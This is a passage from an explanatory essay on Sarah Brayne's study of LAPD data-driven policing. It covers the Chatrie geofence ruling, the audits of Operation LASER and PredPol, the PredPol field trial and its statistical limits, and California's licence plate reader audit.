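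The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence warrant", which required Google to provide data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous locations, then more of the movements of a shorter list of people, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The LAPD had searched for the copper thieves in much the same way, but with cars instead of phones and with data it already had.

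The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The Court rejected both arguments, six to three. It said that even brief monitoring can reveal private matters, and that Google had pressed users to turn the service on, often warning that devices would not "work correctly" without it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito stressed that the data covered a short time around a public place and that Chatrie had opted in.

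The ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant. Google has also moved its users' location histories onto their own devices, so the same request would now return nothing. But many other apps collect location data, and police will normally need a valid warrant to demand it. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in this case was valid, and it remains unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

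The two rulings resolve Brayne's objection to the third-party doctrine for phone locations. *Chatrie* gave less support to her argument about accumulation, because the Court protected even a small amount of phone data and did not consider when separate pieces add up to a search. Licence plate readers are a harder case because the police own many of the cameras, which photograph cars on public roads and cannot follow anyone indoors. Neither ruling settles whether police need a warrant to search years of these photographs, or whether they can buy location data that they would need a warrant to demand.

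### Comparing policing with marketing and care

Because many organisations now use similar data, Brayne suggests that researchers compare the organisations' goals (why they watch people), means (how they do it) and ends (what they do with the results). She takes three kinds of goal from earlier surveillance research. Police practise "categorical suspicion", sorting people by the threat they may pose. Marketers and lenders practise "categorical seduction", sorting people by their value as customers, while hospitals and welfare agencies sort them by need, which is "categorical care".

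Brayne argues that these goals have changed little over the past century, while the means have changed a lot. Researchers could therefore check whether the five changes she found in the LAPD have also happened in a bank or a hospital. The ends these means serve differ greatly, and a wrongful arrest is far more serious than a bad film recommendation.

The framework is most useful where the categories overlap. For example, doctors' electronic records were meant to improve care, but authorities increasingly use them to police the misuse of prescription drugs. In 2014, Brayne described a more striking case, Operation Talon, in which officials telephoned people with outstanding warrants, told them there was a problem with their food stamps or that they were due a bonus, and arrested them when they came to the welfare office. The operation led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006.

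Brayne suggests that surveillance for the purpose of care may reduce inequality, except where it mixes with suspicion or seduction. This may be too generous, because a welfare agency can use its own data to cut off someone's benefits without help from the police. She studied only policing and has not tested the framework, which is a set of questions for other researchers.

### The press, the book and the critics

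CNN covered the article in 2017 and described the dangers as well as the benefits, including how shared data helped detectives. The LAPD and Palantir declined to comment. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor about to publish his own book on the subject, told CNN that the public was largely unaware of the technology and needed to discuss it before it went too far.

Some coverage made the findings sound more dramatic than they were. Boing Boing, a technology and culture blog, presented the work as a study of the crime-forecasting software PredPol and wrote that such tools had turned the police from a law enforcement agency into an intelligence agency. Brayne had described a movement towards intelligence work, and she considered crime forecasting one of the smaller changes. In the university's release, she said that the police were not arresting people based on "pre-crime data". The National Association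 of Criminal Defense Lawyers includes the article in its resource list *Predictive Policing*.

Brayne's book, *Predict and Surveil*, came out in October 2020, a few months after police killed George Floyd. According to The Intercept, some cities were banning predictive policing at the time, while police chiefs elsewhere claimed that more data would solve the problem of racism. In 2017 Brayne had written that data could either reduce or reinforce inequality, but Galoob reports that in the book she wrote that big data "as currently used" increases inequality while appearing objective.

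In further fieldwork for her book, Brayne found that nobody she spoke to could name an audit of how people used the Palantir platform. Christopher Slobogin highlights this finding in his 2022 review for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Officers also complained of "data greed", and many did not understand the software. Slobogin concludes that Palantir's employees were in effect making decisions that the police used to make. That conclusion does not fit the chronic offender lists, which police staff compiled, as Brayne had found.

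Reviews of the book were favourable. Slobogin calls it a necessary starting place for anyone who wants to regulate modern policing, and notes that Brayne found some of the technology, such as plate readers, "plainly useful". Galoob considers it the best account of how technology influences policing in practice, while di Bella values it as an example of how social scientists can study software whose code is secret. The three reviewers mostly praise her access and her legal analysis, and none of them had independent LAPD data to check her findings against.

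Brayne also proposed reforms in the book. According to Galoob, Brayne wants the police to provide an independent justification for new surveillance tools before using them widely, and wants people to be able to see and contest the data that private companies hold on them. She would also judge departments less by arrests and more by how many of the most serious crimes they solve and whether they reduce racial inequality.

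Some activists reject this kind of reform. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that supervising surveillance implies there is a correct way to do it, and that academics and lawyers who design the rules help the police more than the people being policed. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has campaigned on similar grounds against researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped develop and evaluate PredPol. Brayne studied the LAPD's tools but did not build them, so the charge of complicity applies less to her, though the objection to reform does apply to her proposals. How strong that objection is depends on whether a review would ever stop the police from adopting a tool they wanted. If every tool passed, the reviews would mainly make surveillance look more legitimate.

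## What audits, trials and later records show

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, ordered a review of Operation LASER and PredPol. Its Office of the Inspector General carried out the review. Unlike Brayne, the auditors could make counts from the department's whole database of chronic offenders. They were less able than she was to learn why officers acted as they did, because they relied mostly on what officers had written down.

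The auditors also looked at a later period and more of the city than Brayne did. LASER ran only in the Newton Division until 2015, when Brayne's fieldwork was ending, but by 2018 it had reached 16 of the 21 divisions. The central database dates from 2017, and the divisions had not moved all their older records into it. Brayne and the auditors may therefore both be right about what they saw, even where they disagree.

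### Who was on the lists

The database held 637 people when the department suspended it in August 2018, and 234 of them counted as active. Nobody could tell how long each person had been on a list, because staff ticked or unticked a box without recording the date.

LASER was supposed to find the most violent repeat offenders, but 112 of the 637 people listed had no points. The database broke down the scores of only 255 people. Of these, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. These figures may make the lists look slightly worse than they were, because the auditors calculated the number of arrests by dividing points by five, and the original rules gave five points for a violent history of any length. Someone with several old arrests could therefore appear to have only one.

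The auditors visited eight divisions and found that two did not use the points. Five took names from officers' informal suggestions, and three reported calculating the points anyway to enter the person in the database. Three divisions listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Brayne had argued that scores put numbers on judgments officers already made, and in some divisions officers did choose the person first and calculate the score afterwards.

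The Office of the Inspector General also found that only nine of the 16 divisions that supplied bulletins used the approved format, which warned officers that being listed was not grounds for a stop. One division's bulletins told officers to stop the person and, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". This makes Galoob's worry about bootstrapping more serious, because he had assumed the bulletins carried the warning.

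### Which police contacts counted

The auditors and Brayne differ on how police contacts added points, the rule that mattered most to her argument. The officer she interviewed added a point for every police contact. According to the department's documents, a person got a point for every "quality" contact in the previous two years. None of the documents defined "quality", but staff told the auditors it meant a field interview card describing an incident that involved a gun.

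In the earlier example, ten recorded stops raised a man's score from 20 points to 30. If only gun-related contacts count and the stops were for jaywalking, his score stays at 20 and ordinary stops no longer create a feedback loop.

The Smart Policing Initiative's *Reducing Gun-Related Violence through Operation LASER* (2012), a report by the programme's designers, already used the word "quality", so the department did not invent it for the auditors. But the database suggests that some divisions counted contacts more loosely than staff claimed. Several people had between 20 and 45 "quality" contacts. Forty-five in two years is almost one every two weeks, and it is hard to believe that each involved a gun. Brayne's officer also had no reason to invent a rule that made his unit look bad. Most likely, the written rule was vague and divisions applied it differently.

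Most people's scores did not depend on a long series of stops. More than half of the 255 people with detailed scores had fewer than five contact points, and nearly a tenth had none. The loop Brayne described probably had a strong effect on only a minority of those listed.

In 2017 the department changed the rules to give five points for each violent-crime arrest and each gun incident in the previous two years, so one such arrest counted as much as five contacts. This gave minor stops less influence and arrests more, though arrests are also police decisions. The instructions had no rule for arrests that prosecutors had rejected or that had not led to a conviction.

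### What happened to the people listed

Brayne saw a division that assigned undercover units to some of the people with the highest scores. The auditors found much less activity in most places. Of the eight divisions they visited, two did nothing further about the people on their lists, and another told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list every day. Almost 30% of the people in the database had no updates on file.

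The auditors read all 2,250 updates. About a fifth described parole or probation checks and other attempts to find someone, and officers failed to find the person in about 70% of these cases. They failed about as often when they tried to watch people covertly. In 79 updates, officers appeared to have used stock wording to record a failed visit, so some of these visits may have been perfunctory. The auditors could connect one complaint and one use of force to the programme.

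The auditors concluded that LASER's direct effect on most listed people was somewhat limited. That is plausible for 2018, but for about half of the recorded activity, including most of the stops and arrests, they could not tell whether LASER had prompted it. The Newton division, where the programme began, supplied only four bulletins and reported that its officers had received none of them. Newton had presumably used bulletins more in earlier years, since the programme's designers counted 124 in the first year.

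### The racial comparison

The database did not record race, so the auditors looked it up. Active chronic offenders were 53% Latino, 31% black and 15% white. The LAPD's arrests for violent crime from 2012 to 2018 were 49% Latino, 34% black and 12% white. Black and Latino people together therefore made up about the same share of LASER's active chronic offenders as of violent-crime arrests.

Critics of the programme did not accept that this made it fair. KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019) reports that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argued that parole status and gang membership served as proxies for race. Arrests are also a disputed benchmark because they depend on where the police patrol and whom they choose to arrest. If the police arrest black people too readily, a list drawn from arrest records will share that bias and closely match the benchmark.

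This objection is weaker for violent crime than for drug offences, because victims often report violence themselves and officers have less choice about whether to investigate. But violent-crime arrests are a poor benchmark for people some divisions had listed for property crime. The programme also required every division to keep at least 12 names, however much violence it had. The comparison can show whether LASER added to the racial skew in arrests, but not how much of that skew was unfair to begin with.

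### Did LASER reduce crime?

Justice & Security Strategies, the consulting firm that helped design LASER and then evaluated it, received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal grants that the department spent on the programme.

For their 2012 report, the designers compared monthly crime in Newton with that in 18 other divisions. After LASER began, Newton averaged 5.4 fewer violent crimes a month than expected from its earlier trend, and the other divisions had no similar fall. This comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after one, but it covers only ten months in one division. The team had chosen Newton partly because it had so much gun crime, and places chosen at a bad time often improve anyway. Newton also had a new captain who was keen on data, and he may have contributed to the improvement.

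The Smart Policing Initiative reported that the police had arrested 87 of the 124 people named in bulletins by August 2012. That count is not much help in judging whether the bulletins prevented crime, because the unit had picked people with long police records, who were likely to be arrested again, and then asked patrols to look for them.

A second study by the firm's researchers is more informative because it separated the two halves of the programme. The offender lists covered all of Newton, but only the hot spots got extra patrols. Uchida and Swatt (2013), in *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol*, found that gun crime fell only in districts that had both. *Individuals*, an online summary from the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, reports that the 2% fall in districts with the lists alone was not statistically significant. The lists may still have helped in the hot spots,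 since no district had extra patrols without them. But the designers had reason to want the lists to work, so their failure to find a clear effect is fairly strong evidence against the lists.

The auditors found no studies of LASER in other divisions, so they made a rough comparison. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the high-crime zones and by 4% in the rest of the same divisions. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 divisions and the same or worse in the other six. The figures for hours of police presence were unreliable. About half of those hours came from unattended cars, and three zones included a police building, so cars parked there counted as patrols.

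### The PredPol trial

The evidence on PredPol is better because it comes from a randomised trial. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested it in three LAPD divisions over 510 test days between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes per shift as likely locations for burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw then decided which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds.

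The algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did. In the Southwest Division, on days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, 4.7% of crimes fell inside its boxes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes and an expected 1% for boxes placed at random. This supports the captains against the patrol officers who told Brayne that they already knew where the crime was, although the trial tested analysts, not officers. The algorithm's success was still modest, since more than 95% of crimes happened outside its boxes.

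The best-known result, from Mohler and colleagues, is that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4%. They got this figure by fitting the equation Y = μ + βX, not by comparing crime on algorithm days with crime on analyst days. Y is the number of crimes in a division on a given day, X is the minutes officers spent in the boxes that day, and μ is the number of crimes expected with no such patrols. On algorithm days β was about −0.00098, or roughly one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes. At average patrol levels this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of about 58, which is 7.4%.

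The weakness is that nobody randomised how long officers patrolled the boxes. Officers visited them when they had no calls to answer, so they would have had less time for patrols on days with a lot of crime. Crime and patrol time would then move in opposite directions even if the patrols had no effect. A direct comparison of algorithm days with analyst days gives a less impressive result. The Foothill Division had 62 of each, with 346 of the targeted crimes on algorithm days and 347 on analyst days.

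The effect on analyst days was about half as large and not statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledge in a 2018 follow-up, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm's map was better at preventing crime.

The follow-up used the same trial to test for racial bias. The shares of arrests that were of black, Latino and white people did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when officers used the algorithm's map, but those boxes also contained more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

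The test by Brantingham and colleagues is useful evidence, but it addresses only part of Brayne's concern. The analysts also worked from police records, so both maps could have sent officers to the same over-policed streets. By the paper's figures, arrests made up only 1.6% of the LAPD's contacts with the public, so the test leaves out nearly all of the stops that might have ended up on field interview cards. Brantingham and colleagues say that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also warn that the result might not hold if a forecast used arrests or personal information as well as reported thefts and burglaries.

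Of the seven people who wrote up the original trial, two had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and two worked for the police forces taking part. Both co-founders also worked on the follow-up. The authors disclosed these interests, and the random draw limits how far an author's hopes can affect the outcome, but an independent trial would be more convincing. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that a randomised test of crime forecasting by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

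By 2019 the LAPD was also using PredPol much less intensively than in the trial. The location trackers that the officers' union had resisted were now running in most patrol cars, so the auditors could see how long each visit to a box lasted. In January 2019 about 74% of the 24,247 visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted under 30 seconds, compared with an average stop of 20 minutes in the trial. The figures are not quite comparable, because many of the 2019 visits were probably officers driving through, which officers in the trial, who logged their own stops, would not have recorded.

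Total time spent in the forecast boxes is a fairer comparison. In January 2019, patrol cars spent about two hours a day in an average division's boxes, compared with roughly ten in the trial. If the trial's equation were right, two hours a day would prevent less than one crime a week. These records are consistent with Brayne's ride-alongs, during which most officers showed little interest in the forecasts.

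### How the two programmes ended

The department stopped using the chronic offender lists in August 2018, but the public did not find out until the following March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the chief, Michel Moore, and other leaders ended the rest of LASER on April 10th, 2019, the day after police commissioners questioned whether such programmes worked. A spokesman said the data was "inconsistent". Moore had told the commissioners that the programmes had helped bring crime rates to their lowest in years.

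The department used PredPol for another year. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo of April 15th, 2020, in which Moore ended its use immediately because of the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reports that he mentioned projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The auditors had found a year earlier that the company was providing the software free, so the department may have expected to start paying. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition did not believe the explanation and credited his group's campaign. Both the campaign and the budget probably mattered, since nobody could show that the software worked, which would have made it easy to cut.

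The LAPD's handling of LASER and PredPol bears on Brayne's two explanations for why police adopt big data. If the department had wanted the tools mainly because they reduced crime, it would have had good reason to measure whether they did. Instead, it expanded LASER from one division to 16 based on evaluations of the first, and it used PredPol for about eight years without reliable records of how officers used it. It dropped both only after public criticism, and it did not say that either had failed to reduce crime. This fits the institutional explanation better, although many officers may still have believed the tools worked.

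### Licence plate readers and linked data

The commission's review covered risk scores and forecasts, which Brayne had ranked as the smallest of the five changes. The commission left out licence plate readers, although they came up at the public meeting that led to the review. Plate readers relate to another of the changes, the collection of data on people with no police contact, and the best figures on that change come from the state.

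The California State Auditor (2020) examined license plate readers at four agencies, including the LAPD. The LAPD had stored more than 320 million images, about 80 for every resident of the area it polices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit: Privacy rules lacking in California’s use of license plate readers* (2020), most of the agencies' images were unrelated to criminal cases. Of the LAPD's images, 99.9% showed vehicles that were not on a police list when photographed.

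The auditor's figures strongly support Brayne's claim that the cameras work as a dragnet. Police can need an image later, as they did when they looked for the copper thieves, so 99.9% of the images were not necessarily useless. But the figures don't show how often police needed an image later, so they aren't enough to judge whether the benefit justified keeping so many.

The state auditor also found that the four agencies had not fully followed a 2016 state law on protecting drivers' privacy, according to Techwire, a news site on government technology. One recommendation was that the LAPD check by April 2020 whether its system kept complete logs of who searched the images, since nobody can audit searches without them. In October 2021, the LAPD cited a December 2020 order covering access records and periodic audits, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation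 24 Responses* (2020), a page that tracks the department's progress. The department had kept its plate readers after giving up LASER and PredPol, and it now had a written rule on auditing them. That is some progress, but Brayne's later finding that nobody could name an audit of the Palantir platform gives reason to ask whether anyone carried out the audits.

There is less evidence on the other two changes, automatic alerts and the linking of databases. The Office of the Inspector General did not assess either, but its attempt to measure PredPol patrols shows one difficulty with combining data, which is that linking records does not make them more accurate. The Palantir platform and PredPol's own system both recorded the hours officers spent in forecast boxes. For the Devonshire Division in 2018, Palantir showed 3,877 hours and PredPol 901. For Harbor, Palantir showed nine hours and PredPol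 373. Palantir's figures depended on officers entering a code when they arrived and closing it when they left, while PredPol's came from trackers in the cars.
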